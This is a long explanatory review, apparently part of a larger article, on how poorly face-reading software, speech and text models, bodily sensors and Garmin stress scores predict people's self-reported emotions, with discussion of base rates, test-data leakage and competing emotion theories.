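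Software makes the coding faster. FaceReader, which the Dutch company Noldus sells to researchers and businesses, first locates the face. Version 7 then runs two classifiers in parallel and merges their results into a score for each emotion. One classifier uses 500 key points and was trained on more than 1,000 hand-coded expressions, and the other is a neural network. A separate module estimates 20 action units. FaceReader calculates valence as the difference between the intensities of positive and negative emotions, so errors in the emotion scores carry over into the valence score.

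### Three theories of expression

Basic emotion theory, which Ekman developed, holds that a small number of emotions evolved with distinctive signals that people everywhere share. An angry person may still not scowl, because people follow display rules, the social norms about when to show or hide a feeling. An employee may smile at a boss she is furious with, for example. Some neurological evidence supports this distinction between spontaneous expression and deliberate control. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, describe patients with one kind of brain damage who can pose a smile but do not smile spontaneously at something pleasant, and patients with another kind who show the reverse. Later proponents, including the psychologist Dacher Keltner, have proposed characteristic expressions for more than 20 states and accept that no set of movements accompanies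 every instance of an emotion. In this theory, expressions are still signals of emotion, though other processes can alter or mask them.

According to Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the brain uses categories learned from experience to make sense of sensations from the body and the surroundings, and an emotion is what a person experiences when the brain applies one of these categories. Moulds, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures*, compare emotion words to colour words, which divide a continuous spectrum into shared categories. On this view, instances of anger need not share a facial expression. An angry person might scowl to intimidate a rival, laugh at an insult, or sit still in a meeting. Basic emotion theory would treat the laugh as interference with the expression of anger, whereas Barrett's theory treats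 it as one of the ways people express anger and holds that nobody could identify it as anger from the face alone.

Cowen and Keltner's semantic space theory starts from data instead of a list of emotions. Researchers collect a very large number of reports or expressions and calculate how many separate dimensions are needed to describe the data, which is usually well above six. Emotions such as awe and awkwardness occupy regions of this space and blend gradually into neighbouring emotions. The theory predicts that faces carry information about many of these states and that cultures differ mainly in how intensely people show them.

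*Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, an online review of both psychologists' work, argues that each is right to reject the view they attribute to the other, and that they disagree less than they seem to think. The differences matter even less to someone deciding whether to buy an anger detector. All three theories allow that a person can be angry without scowling and can scowl without being angry, and the buyer needs to know how often each happens.

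### Accuracy on posed faces

Most accuracy figures for face-reading software come from posed expressions. Skiendziel and colleagues tested FaceReader 7 on 80 people who had each posed six emotions, and it classified 80% of the expressions correctly. In an earlier test on other collections of faces, version 6 classified 88% correctly, from 76% for anger to 96% for happiness.

The people in the 2019 test copied reference photographs of each emotion as accurately as they could. They practised in front of a mirror, coached by two experimenters, one of them a certified FACS trainer, and repeated any expression that did not match its photograph well enough. According to Dawel and colleagues, the people in such photographs had followed instructions to move particular muscles, without any mention of an emotion. A classification counted as correct if FaceReader gave the expression the same emotion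 label as the photograph. The 80% therefore measures how well the program recognises careful copies of Ekman's reference photographs, and neither the people in the test nor those in the photographs had to feel any emotion. Dawel and colleagues conclude that posed faces can show how observers respond to an expression but can't show whether observers are right about the feeling behind it, a limit that also applies when the observer is a program.

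Spontaneous expressions are weaker than posed ones, and even detecting the facial movements is less reliable. Under ideal laboratory conditions, automated coding agrees with expert coders more than 90% of the time. *More than just smiling* (Manokara, Teulings and colleagues, 2026) used a setting closer to ordinary life. In it, 163 Dutch speakers sat alone with a camera and recounted times when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. They then picked the few seconds of each recording where they thought they had shown the emotion most intensely. FaceReader 9 scored 25 facial actions in the resulting 3,541 clips, and a certified coder spent about 200 hours checking 264 of them by hand.

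Only 10 of the 25 actions reached the team's threshold score of 0.65. The score combines the share of the coder's detections that the software also made with the share of the software's detections that the coder confirmed. The team discarded the other 15 actions, which is a large loss, although some of the disagreement may have been the coder's error, since there was only one coder.

The 10 remaining actions separated the emotions only slightly. Raised cheeks appeared in 90% of the clips of amusement and were 28% more likely there than in the set as a whole, the largest difference. A raised chin appeared in 74% of the clips of determination but was only 4% more likely there than elsewhere. Five emotions, including admiration and awe, had no characteristic action. Interest, the listed emotion closest to engagement, was associated with turning the head to the side, which a classroom camera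 system could easily score as inattention. Manokara and colleagues point out that comparing pleasant emotions only with each other is a hard test, and that the differences would probably be larger if the set had included negative emotions.

### From the feeling to the face and back

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on whether people can infer anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from faces. It distinguishes forward inference, such as how likely an angry person is to scowl, from reverse inference, such as how likely a scowling person is to be angry. Laboratory studies mostly estimate the first, by making people angry and filming them, but a product that reports anger from faces depends on the second.

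Barrett and colleagues require four kinds of evidence to justify a reverse inference. People who feel the emotion should make the expected face often. (The review calls this reliability, but does not mean agreement between raters.) They should seldom make that face otherwise. Both findings should hold across situations and populations, and there should be independent evidence that the people in the studies felt the emotion. Rates of 70% to 90% count as strong support, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

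The review concluded that people make the expected faces more often than chance, but not consistently or specifically enough for the faces to be diagnostic of any emotion. In The Times' coverage of the review, *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Barrett said that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry.

The 70% threshold is open to question. Researchers first proposed these bands for a different kind of study, in which observers choose a word for a photograph. A rare expression can also be informative. If people scowled in only a quarter of their angry moments but never at any other time, a system that reported anger only when they scowled would never raise a false alarm. So the review's stronger evidence against anger detectors is that people also scowl for many other reasons, such as confusion, concentration or indigestion.

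Independent evidence of the feeling is the hardest requirement to satisfy, and Barrett and colleagues note that studies almost never address it. They would prefer an objective measure that doesn't rely on anyone's report. But if emotions are constructed as Barrett believes, there may be no such measure, in which case no expression could pass the strictest version of this test. In practice, researchers compare faces with self-reports.

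### Is a correlation of 0.30 large?

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, combined the existing studies of the same six emotions in three meta-analyses. The first included only studies that used FACS and looked for the complete predicted expression, and it found an average effect size of 0.13 for co-occurrence of emotion and expression. If this effect size is read as a proportion, the full expression accompanied the emotion about one time in eight. When they also counted partial expressions and other coding systems, the average rose to 0.23. The third meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.30 between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly they showed the predicted expression. The association was greatest for disgust and smallest for surprise. They concluded that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur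 with their predicted facial signal".

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They pointed out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology. They also objected that the main analyses left out designs that follow the same person through several emotions, and that the main analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement. They expected that including these studies would have made the effects even larger. Durán and Fernández-Dols replied in the same journal with *Basic emotions do not reliably co-occur with predicted facial expressions*, standing by their conclusion.

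The objection about designs that follow one person has some force, because people's faces differ at rest and comparisons between people include those differences. The rest of the dispute is largely about what "reliably" means. A correlation of 0.30 should satisfy a psychologist who wants to know whether feelings influence faces, since most effects that psychologists study are weaker, but it should not satisfy someone who wants to judge an individual. If feelings and expressions are normally distributed and correlate at 0.30, then for two people picked at random, the one with the stronger expression will have the stronger feeling about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

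### When a scowl means anger

An expression that is associated with an emotion can be an even less reliable sign of it when the emotion is rare. Suppose people scowl in 30% of their angry moments and in 5% of all other moments, and that they are angry 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 moments, 50 are angry, and 15 of those come with a scowl. The other 950 produce 47.5 scowls. A system that labels every scowl as anger would therefore be right for 15 of 62.5 scowls, or 24% of the time. It would also miss the 35 angry moments without a scowl.

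In this invented example, a scowl raises the probability of anger from 5% to 24%. The correlation between scowling and anger is 0.23, slightly above the social psychology average of about 0.21. Witkower and colleagues could fairly call the association substantial, but a system that labeled every scowl as anger would still be wrong about three times out of four.

| Scowls in angry moments | Scowls in other moments | Share of moments that are angry | Chance that a scowl means anger |
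|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 5% | 24% |
| 70% | 5% | 5% | 42% |
| 30% | 1% | 5% | 61% |
| 30% | 5% | 50% | 86% |

Even if people scowled in 70% of their angry moments, which would be strong evidence by the standards of the 2019 review, most scowls would still have another cause. Making scowls rarer in other moments helps more than raising that 70%. The last row resembles a laboratory study in which researchers provoke anger half of the time. The same software reading the same faces would look impressively accurate there, because 86% of scowls would occur with anger. A developer could correctly report that figure, but in a school where pupils are angry 5% of the time, it would be 24%.

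### Actors with a script

The weak associations may arise because people in laboratories feel only mild emotions or hide them. Professional actors, by contrast, have good reason to make emotions visible. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, studied 604 photographs of well-known performers from two books by the photographer Howard Schatz. Schatz had given each actor a short scenario. In one, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley.

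A sample of 839 people read the scenarios without the photographs and rated how strongly each would evoke 13 emotions. The team assigned each scenario to its highest-rated emotion. Three FACS experts coded the faces by hand, because certified coders had found that the available software systematically misjudged some action units. The team then compared each face with the expression that basic emotion theory predicts. The score was twice the number of active units the two shared, divided by the sum of the active units in each. For example, a face with units 4, 5 and 7 would score 6/7, or 0.86, against a predicted anger expression of units 4, 5, 7 and 23.

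Only fear, happiness and surprise had expressions that were at least moderately consistent and specific. Anger, with 128 scenarios, did not. The team also had an algorithm group the scenarios by their emotion ratings, without using the 13 categories. It produced 80 clusters, 34 of which had moderately similar faces. One of these resembled the predicted expression for fear and another a blend of fear and surprise, while the other 32 matched none of the predicted expressions. Le Mau and colleagues note that many clusters were more consistent than the standard emotion categories. This comparison is limited because ten of the twelve most consistent clusters contained only two to four faces, and the team had chosen the number of clusters that gave the greatest consistency.

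Barrett is the study's senior author, and her theory predicts this result. A defender of basic emotion theory could reply that the biker might first be astonished, or that an actor with a good script avoids the obvious face. The photographs record intended emotion, and the emotion names came from readers who weren't told what each actor had in mind. So the study provides little evidence about what people do when they are angry. It is stronger evidence against the assumption, common in dataset building, that a skilled actor asked to portray anger will produce the template angry face.

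### What 45,231 reactions reveal

The largest study of felt emotion and spontaneous faces comes from the founders of semantic space theory. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) showed people 2,185 short videos of subjects such as births, accidents, practical jokes and landscapes while they sat in front of their own webcams. The 1,332 participants in the English-language survey came mostly from North America and Europe, and another 61 took part in Japan. Participants recorded 45,231 reactions, chose what they felt from 34 emotions and rated the intensity of each. Several of the researchers worked for Google or for Hume AI, an emotion-software company that Cowen founded, so they had a commercial interest in finding that faces are informative.

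The participants' reports varied along 21 dimensions shared by the English-language and Japanese surveys. To see how many of these showed in the face, the team described each recording with 102 numbers, partly from human raters and partly from a neural network, and used them to predict the emotions that each video evoked. Faces predicted at least 12 dimensions, twice the traditional six. But sadness and anger shared a dimension, as did fear and anxiety, even though products report these feelings separately.

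The predictions worked better when they used the averaged reactions of more viewers. With many viewers, the correlation between predicted and reported emotion approached 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. With a single viewer, it was 0.26 and 0.14. Under the study's formula for the effect of averaging, ten American viewers would give a correlation of about 0.56 and twenty about 0.62. A film studio could therefore use a room full of faces to judge whether audiences find a scene funny, but a teacher would learn rather little about one pupil from the same technology.

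The figure of 0.26 describes how well one person's face predicts what viewers in general felt about the video, not how well it predicts that person's own feelings. In a separate analysis, the team compared people's faces with their own reports and found that 70% of the variance that faces explained was specific to the individual. Someone who found a prank cruel while others laughed tended to look different from them. This is good evidence that faces carry information about individual feelings. The team could not establish how accurate such individual predictions are, because they did not know how consistently people would report the same feeling twice.

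The team had also given participants an unusual instruction, because people in the pilot had suppressed their reactions: "React in a way that would allow others to understand your feelings." The results are therefore a better guide to what faces can communicate than to what they reveal when someone works alone at a laptop.

A model trained on American faces could barely predict the feelings of Japanese viewers, with a correlation of 0.01. Cowen and colleagues then rescaled each facial measure within each country, so that a small smile in a restrained group counted as much as a broad one in an expressive group, and the correlation rose to 0.67. They take this as evidence against the constructionist view that the meanings of expressions vary greatly between cultures. The result suggests that most of the difference between the two countries was in the intensity of expressions, although it rests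 on 61 Japanese participants. A company can rescale its scores like this only if it has data from the new population and knows which population each face belongs to.

### FaceReader and people's own reports

The same distinction between one face and many explains why two recent studies of FaceReader seem to contradict each other. Moulds and colleagues induced one mood in each participant. Some looked at babies and happy couples while listening to Mozart, some saw victims of war and famine with the theme from *Schindler's List*, and others saw neutral scenes. Participants' self-reports matched the induced mood. On a scale from −116 to 116, average self-reported valence among those who simply watched was 51 in the happy group and −28 in the sad one. FaceReader's valence scores did not differ significantly between the groups. Across the 93 people with enough usable video, the correlation between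 FaceReader's valence scores and self-reported valence was −0.001.

In *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, Shepelenko, Kosonogov and Shestakova (2026) showed 88 people 32 pictures of dogs, from cheerful puppies to visibly ill animals, and let them donate money for each one. About half of the participants wore electrodes that measured facial muscle activity. Among the 45 without electrodes, FaceReader's valence closely tracked reported valence, with a correlation of 0.87.

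| Study | Faces | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skiendziel and colleagues | 80 people copying templates | Name of the template | 80% correct |
| Moulds and colleagues | 93 people, one mood each | Each person's own report | Correlation of −0.001 |
| Shepelenko and colleagues, no electrodes | 45 people viewing 32 pictures | Average report for each picture | Correlation of 0.87 |
| Shepelenko and colleagues, with electrodes | Up to 43 people viewing 32 pictures | Average report for each picture | Correlation of 0.46 |

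The 0.87 is a correlation across 32 pictures. For each picture, the team averaged FaceReader's scores over all viewers, averaged the viewers' reports in the same way, and then correlated the two sets of averages. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual faces. If those differences are independent and nothing else limits accuracy, a correlation of only 0.26 between one viewer's score and a picture's general pleasantness rises to 0.87 when the scores of 45 viewers are averaged. The study therefore shows that FaceReader can identify the pictures people find sad, but not that it can detect sadness in a particular viewer.

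The designs also differ in whether they compare people with themselves. Suppose Anna's resting face gets a valence score of −0.2 and Ben's gets 0.1, and that a pleasant picture raises anyone's score by 0.1 while an unpleasant one lowers it by 0.1. Anna then scores −0.1 after seeing puppies, and Ben scores 0 after seeing war photographs. Comparing their scores makes Ben look happier, but comparing each score with that person's resting score shows that Anna's rose and Ben's fell. Moulds and colleagues compared different people, so differences between resting faces stayed in the data. Shepelenko and colleagues calibrated the program to each face and subtracted the score from the last second before each picture appeared. Without that subtraction, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.71.

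Earlier studies that showed the same people different pictures also had more success, but it was limited. In one that Moulds and colleagues describe, FaceReader detected reactions to pleasant pictures about as well as electrodes did but could not distinguish unpleasant pictures from neutral ones. In another, it detected reactions when something surprising, such as a cute puppy, suddenly appeared, but mainly because a few participants were very expressive.

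Moulds and colleagues' result may have causes other than the software. Their participants sat alone, and people show less on their faces without company. The program's scores covered the whole session, whereas participants filled in the questionnaire at the end. The cameras changed halfway through the study. With 93 participants, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.2. It is unlikely to be 0.30, the average in the meta-analysis, even though the participants' reports showed that the pictures and music had changed how they felt.

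In the dog study, electrodes recorded the activity of the muscle that lowers the brow, which correlated at −0.87 with reported valence, again across pictures. FaceReader's valence scores for the same group correlated with reported valence at only 0.46. The participants' faces evidently responded to the pictures, but the program failed to detect much of the response, probably because the electrodes covered part of the brow needed for its analysis. Glasses and beards can also obstruct a camera's view of the face.

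FaceReader's arousal scores did not correlate significantly with reported arousal in either the group with electrodes or the group without them. A lecturer would therefore have little reason to trust such software if it showed a class as calm.

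## Predicting self-reported emotion from voice, text and bodily signals

FaceReader's arousal scores were not clearly related to what people reported feeling. Speech software might do better, because people tend to speak louder and faster when they are worked up, and listeners notice. Speech models predict listeners' ratings of arousal well. El-Tawil and colleagues tested whether they also predict what speakers say they felt.

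### Voices and speakers' own reports

The team trained models on MSP-Podcast, a collection of 151,654 segments of podcast speech from 2,172 speakers. Outside observers had rated the segments for valence and arousal. The team then tested the models on two collections with ratings from both observers and the speakers themselves.

MuSE, the dataset used in Jaiswal's experiment on clip order, contains 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes each. Speakers rated their own valence and arousal immediately after each monologue. IEMOCAP contains acted conversations. Its speakers rated themselves on 2,411 segments, which average 4.3 seconds, after watching the recording.

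The WavLM model used only the audio, while Longformer and ModernBERT used only the transcript. The table gives CCCs. Its second column compares the two sets of human ratings, with the observers' ratings averaged over each monologue for MuSE. The last column gives the score of the better text model.

| Test | Observers vs speakers | Audio model vs observers | Audio model vs speakers | Text model vs speakers |
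|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, arousal | −0.18 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| IEMOCAP, arousal | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

On MuSE, the audio model's CCC for arousal fell from 0.48 against observers' ratings to 0.03 against speakers' own. CCC can be low even when predictions and reports are correlated, but any correlation here is probably small. If predictions and reports had the same spread, a correlation of 0.2 would give a CCC of 0.03 only if their averages were more than three standard deviations apart.

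The second column shows why the audio model did so badly. A model that exactly reproduced the observers' average arousal ratings would have scored −0.18 against the speakers' own ratings. The audio model had learned its training label, the observers' ratings, fairly well, but on MuSE that label did not match how aroused the speakers said they were.

For valence, the better models all scored about 0.3 against the speakers' self-reports, close to the observers' 0.35. A Longformer that the team had trained further on IEMOCAP's self-reports scored highest, at 0.34. gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, matched that score without training on either dataset.

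### Why IEMOCAP looked better

The K-EmoCon team acknowledged that people who watch themselves on a recording may judge their emotions as an observer would. El-Tawil and colleagues think this rewatching likely explains why self-ratings and observer ratings agree much better in IEMOCAP than in MuSE. MuSE speakers rated themselves just after talking, when they could still feel things a listener could not hear, such as a pounding heart.

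IEMOCAP's speakers were also acting. An actor performing an angry scene makes the anger audible on purpose, and may rate the performance more than any feeling behind it. The length of the rated speech seems to matter less. MuSE speakers gave one rating for a two-minute monologue, while observers rated segments of about 12 seconds. Averaging the observers' ratings over each monologue raised their agreement with the speakers on valence only from 0.30 to 0.35, and lowered it on arousal.

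Acting and rewatching occur together in this comparison, so it can't show how much each contributes. Researchers could find out by asking people in unscripted conversations to rate themselves twice, once immediately and once after watching a video of the conversation. Until then, a good score on IEMOCAP's self-reports is weak evidence that a model detects felt emotion in ordinary speech.

The further training on IEMOCAP's self-reports reduced the audio model's score for valence on MuSE from 0.26 to 0.04, apparently because acted voices differ too much from natural ones. Self-report labels therefore do not help by themselves if the people who gave them were doing something quite different from the people the model is tested on.

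### When the subject matters to the speaker

The models did much better on monologues scored as more personally significant to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B score each passage's significance from 1 to 5, taking into account whether the events were real or hypothetical and whether they concerned the speaker or someone else. At level 5, its valence predictions reached a CCC of 0.8 on MuSE and 0.7 on IEMOCAP, compared with 0.49 and 0.65 at level 4. At levels 1 and 2, the CCC was near zero on MuSE and about 0.25 on IEMOCAP. Across models, the team puts the CCC for significant content at about 0.6 to 0.8.

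This makes sense because someone describing her father's funeral is likely to feel roughly what her words suggest, while someone answering a question about a hypothetical holiday may mostly feel something unrelated, such as hunger. But the significance scores are themselves a proxy label, since no speaker said how much a subject mattered to them. The team checked the scores only by reviewing a random 10% for obvious errors.

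The high scores may also partly reflect how widely the speakers' feelings varied. A correlation rises when the true values are more spread out, even if the errors stay the same size. Suppose a prediction is the speaker's true valence plus an error with a standard deviation of 1. If true valence has a standard deviation of 2, as it might when people talk about deaths and weddings, the two correlate at 0.89. If it has a standard deviation of 0.5, they correlate at 0.45. El-Tawil and colleagues report that significance was almost uncorrelated with valence, but that would also be true if the most significant passages were split between very happy and very unhappy. Comparing the average error size at each level of significance would show whether the predictions became more accurate.

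The result can be useful under either explanation, because a system could skip passages that contain little information about the speaker, which would remove many of its worst predictions. The team did not attempt the same analysis for arousal because the predictions were too poor.

### Reading emotions in other people's posts

Much of the information about valence that models get from a monologue is in the words, so valence might be easier to predict from written text. Li and colleagues found low agreement between social media authors and outside annotators, and also tested two ways to improve the annotators' guesses.

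The first was to choose annotators who resembled the author. Each post had three annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three who differed on at least two of these traits. The team scored the annotators with F1, which combines precision (the share of the emotions they named that the author had also marked) with recall (the share of the author's emotions that they named).

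| Labels from | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Annotators unlike the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Five language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

A shared background helped a little. Scored individually, similar annotators had an average F1 of 0.30 and dissimilar ones 0.28. The gap was much larger when their labels were combined by majority vote, with the median post scoring 0.29 for similar annotators and 0 for dissimilar ones. But a majority vote keeps an emotion only if most of a small group picked it from a list of 27.

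The language models' advantage came entirely from recall. The models found more of the authors' emotions, and the emotions they named were right about as often as those named by the similar annotators. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race produced a statistically significant improvement that was too small to matter in practice.

All five models date from 2024 or earlier. A newer paper, *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026), uses 7,200 posts combining text and images, collected from 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland. Participants named the emotion they had felt at the event behind each post and the emotion they had expressed in the post. Three readers then guessed the expressed emotion for each of 1,440 posts. With six emotions to choose from, the readers' majority vote had an F1 of 0.48. A small model trained on the participants'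 own labels reached 0.51, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model not trained on those labels, reached 0.49.

Readers agreed with one another (0.57) more than with the authors (0.47). They evidently shared some misreadings, which explains why combining three readers' judgments barely improved on using one reader's.

In about a tenth of the posts, the main emotion the author expressed was not the main one they had felt. On these posts, F1 was 0.25 lower for readers and 0.21 lower for the model, even though the task was to identify the expressed emotion rather than the felt one. Authors often left out negative feelings but rarely added feelings they had not had, so a model that infers emotion from posts should overestimate how happy people are.

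### What the post leaves out

Bagdon and colleagues replaced the text of each post with the writer's description of the event behind it, removed the words for the target emotion, and trained the same kind of model again. F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.60, and for joy from 0.58 to 0.76. The writers' emotion labels had not changed, so at least part of the original shortfall must come from information that the posts lacked.

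Readers showed a similar pattern. Their F1 was 0.61 on the quarter of posts where their account of the event was closest to the author's, and 0.34 on the quarter where it was furthest from it. The descriptions may make the method look slightly better than it is, because authors wrote them for researchers who had asked for an event that caused a particular emotion, such as anger or sadness. They are probably more to the point than what the same people would tell a colleague.

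A stronger language model can make better use of what a post contains, but it can't recover an event the author never mentioned. Results therefore tend to be better on texts that contain more about the writer's feelings. The SemEval-2026 Task 2 competition used short texts by American service workers who had been asked how they were feeling and who also rated their own valence and arousal. Nearly half of the texts were lists of feeling words.

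*UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that won this part of the competition. The entry used GPT-5, and its predictions correlated with the writers' ratings at 0.67 for valence and 0.55 for arousal, compared with 0.56 and 0.30 for a simple baseline. But a person who writes "tired, annoyed" and then rates her mood has reported her feelings twice, so the model only has to predict one self-report from the other.

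The improvement in predicting arousal came largely from writers whose earlier texts and ratings GPT-5 had seen. People may use the arousal scale differently, and these examples would show how each writer uses it. A system without earlier ratings from a new user would not have this advantage.

The competition also asked teams to predict how a writer's ratings would change from one text to the next. Predictions from the writer's last rating alone correlated with the actual change at 0.62 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Adding a numerical summary of the text lowered the correlations to 0.43 and 0.41. The last rating is expected to predict change, because someone who has just given the highest rating can only stay there or go down. Even if successive ratings had the same spread and were completely unrelated, the last rating would correlate with the change at −0.71. Researchers should therefore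 compare any forecast of mood changes with predictions from the last rating alone before concluding that it reflects insight into the writer.

Relying on text can also change the result of a trial. In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot study of chatbots that teach mindfulness, participants' writing became more positive with a specialised chatbot than with a general one, but their self-reported moods did not differ significantly. Participants rated their mood with emoji, a coarse scale that could have missed a small difference. They may also have picked up the specialised chatbot's way of talking without feeling any better.

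### Twelve teams and thirty bodies

Bodily signals are appealing as a measure of emotion because people seldom choose them. Two early studies each tested a single person. The first reported 81% accuracy in recognising eight emotions, but it counted a prediction as correct when it matched the emotion the person was trying to bring about. The second reported 90% accuracy for valence and 97% for arousal, but it counted a prediction as correct when it fell within the range of other people's ratings of the photographs the person had viewed.

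In *Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts*, Coles, Perz and colleagues (2025) had twelve research teams compete to predict self-reported emotion from bodily signals. The data came from thirty volunteers in Germany who had watched eight video clips of two to three minutes, two each for fear, boredom, relaxation and amusement. While watching, they moved a joystick to rate their valence and arousal on nine-point scales. Sensors recorded their heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, skin temperature and the activity of muscles in the cheek, brow and shoulder. The teams could use any method to predict the joystick ratings from these signals.

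The organisers ran four tests on each team's models, dividing the data differently for each. They compared the models' errors with those from guessing at random and from always predicting the average rating in the training data.

| Test data | What the model had already seen in training | Teams that beat the average |
|---|---|---|
| New people | Other people watching the same clips | 7 of 12 |
| Later parts of each clip | The same person watching the start of the same clip | 7 of 12 |
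| A new emotion | The same person during the other three emotions | 5 of 12 |
| A new clip | The same person during another clip for the same emotion | 3 of 12 |

Every team beat random guessing in all four tests, but only 22 of the 48 results beat simply predicting the average from the training data, which uses no bodily signals. A company that compared its product only with random guessing could truthfully advertise success for any of these models.

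The number of successful teams is only a rough guide to which test is hardest, because the average is a better guess in some tests than in others. If both fear clips are missing from the training data, the average comes from the other three emotions and may be far from how people rate fear. Team 1 predicted new people better than later parts of a clip, while Team 4 did the opposite. Either team working alone might have drawn a confident conclusion about whether the bodily signs of emotion are the same in everyone.

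The organisers then took three promising models and replaced the bodily signals in the test data with random numbers. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 tests, so the models had learned something from the signals. But the real signals improved predictions by at most 0.33 points on a nine-point scale. Even this may overstate their value, since a model can predict worse on random numbers merely because they differ from its training data. Swapping real recordings between people or clips would be a fairer control.

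### How the answers leak into the test

Some of the high accuracies reported for bodily signals probably come from leakage, where the training data contain information about the test answers that the model would not have in real use.

Suppose a team cuts each recording into five-second windows and assigns the windows to training or test at random. One window from Anna's first fear clip goes into the test set, and the windows just before and after it go into training. Her heart rate and her rating hardly change in five seconds. A model can therefore copy the label of the most similar training window without learning how fear affects the body.

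Keeping each recording whole prevents this, but Anna's other recordings may still be in the training data. If she has an unusually slow pulse and rates everything as pleasant, the model can recognise her pulse and predict a high rating. If 40% of the variance in ratings comes from stable differences between people, the predictions of a model that only recognises people will have a correlation of √0.4, or about 0.63, with the ratings of people in the training data, and zero with those of new people.

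Testing on new people removes that shortcut but leaves another. Everyone watches the same clips, so if a door slams one minute into a frightening clip, most viewers' skin conductance will jump at that moment. A model can learn to recognise the clip from the timing of the jump and predict the rating that other viewers gave. It will seem to detect what new people feel, but it would make the same prediction for someone who found the clip funny. The test with new clips prevents this, and fewer teams beat the average in that test than in any other.

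Teams can also leak information by tuning their models to the test set. Coles and colleagues let each team try its models up to three times on half of the test data, and eight teams did so. With at most three attempts per team, the effect of this leakage is probably small.

Whether it is fair to test a model on people in its training data depends on the product. A watch that its owner calibrates for a month may legitimately use her earlier data, but a camera pointed at job applicants has no earlier data on them. For the SemEval texts, Shah, Shah and Aryal (2026), in *AI4PC-Howard University at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, put all of each writer's texts in either the training set or the test set. The competition itself included both new writers and writers in the training data, so Hryhoryeva and colleagues could tell that their success in predicting arousal depended on the writers in the training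 data.

### Stress scores from a watch

Millions of people wear devices that are meant to measure stress. Garmin's watches, for example, calculate a stress score from 0 to 100 using heart rate, variation in the time between heartbeats, and physical activity, and any score above 25 counts as stress. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores with self-reports from students in the Netherlands, who wore the watch for 85 days and answered four short surveys a day on their phones.

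Among the 730 students in the stress analysis, self-reported stress and the watch's score were almost unrelated. When a student's answer to "I feel stressed right now" rose by one point on a seven-point scale, the watch's score in the surrounding half hour rose by an average of 0.49 points out of 100. The standardised association, roughly a correlation, was 0.026. Time of day had a far larger effect, with evening scores about 23 points above morning ones. With other time windows, the average rise in the watch's score stayed small, between 0.17 and 0.67 points.

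The association between reported stress and the watch's score varied between students. If it follows a normal distribution, as the team assumed in its statistical model, the score went down as reported stress went up for about 35% of students. Calibrating the score to each student would not make it a good measure of reported stress, because even for a student whose association was one standard deviation above the average, an extra point of reported stress went with fewer than two extra points on the watch.

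Noise alone is unlikely to explain the weak correlation. Even if only a quarter of the variance in each measure were reliable, correcting for attenuation would raise the correlation to only about 0.10. The same students' reports of how well they had slept were associated with how long the watch recorded them sleeping (standardised association 0.26), so they were not answering at random. Tiredness was weakly associated with Garmin's "body battery" score, in the expected direction (−0.08).

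Part of the problem may be that the students were seldom very stressed. Their average answer was 2.4 out of 7, and the study excluded people with moderate or severe depression. The watch's scores are also oddly distributed, with a break at 25 and 57% of values at or below it. Siepe and colleagues speculate that Garmin may want to avoid telling customers too often that they are stressed.

A racing heart can accompany pleasant excitement as well as stress. In *Are you stressed or just excited?*, 95 Dutch students reported their emotions five times a day for 28 days. Garmin's "Stress Score" was associated with positive emotions of high and moderate intensity but not with negative ones, and it was lower when students felt calm or relaxed. The score therefore has some convergent validity as a measure of not being relaxed, but it fails as a measure of stress. The paper calls the score's name incorrect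 and misleading.

*Emotion recognition systems with electrodermal activity* (D'Amelio, Galán and colleagues, 2025), a review of skin-conductance systems, found the same limitation on a larger scale in its meta-analysis, where models predicted arousal better than valence. The team had registered this hypothesis in advance because the nerves that prepare the body for action also control the sweat glands. A system that relies on skin conductance can therefore be expected to detect that something has affected a person more easily than whether they liked it.

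Wearable data may still contain information about stress. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a chatbot that uses such data, cites earlier work in which wearable data tracked people's self-reported stress from day to day. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) found that heart rate was more strongly associated with self-reported stress than any other physiological measure it tested, and that Garmin's stress score had only marginal predictive value. Some information may therefore be lost when the manufacturer turns the signals into a score.

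### Missing information, noisy reports or the wrong label?

A low correlation with self-reports could mean that the signal lacks the information, that the reports contain a lot of error, or that the model was trained on data from the wrong people. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the studies differ in which explanations they can rule out.

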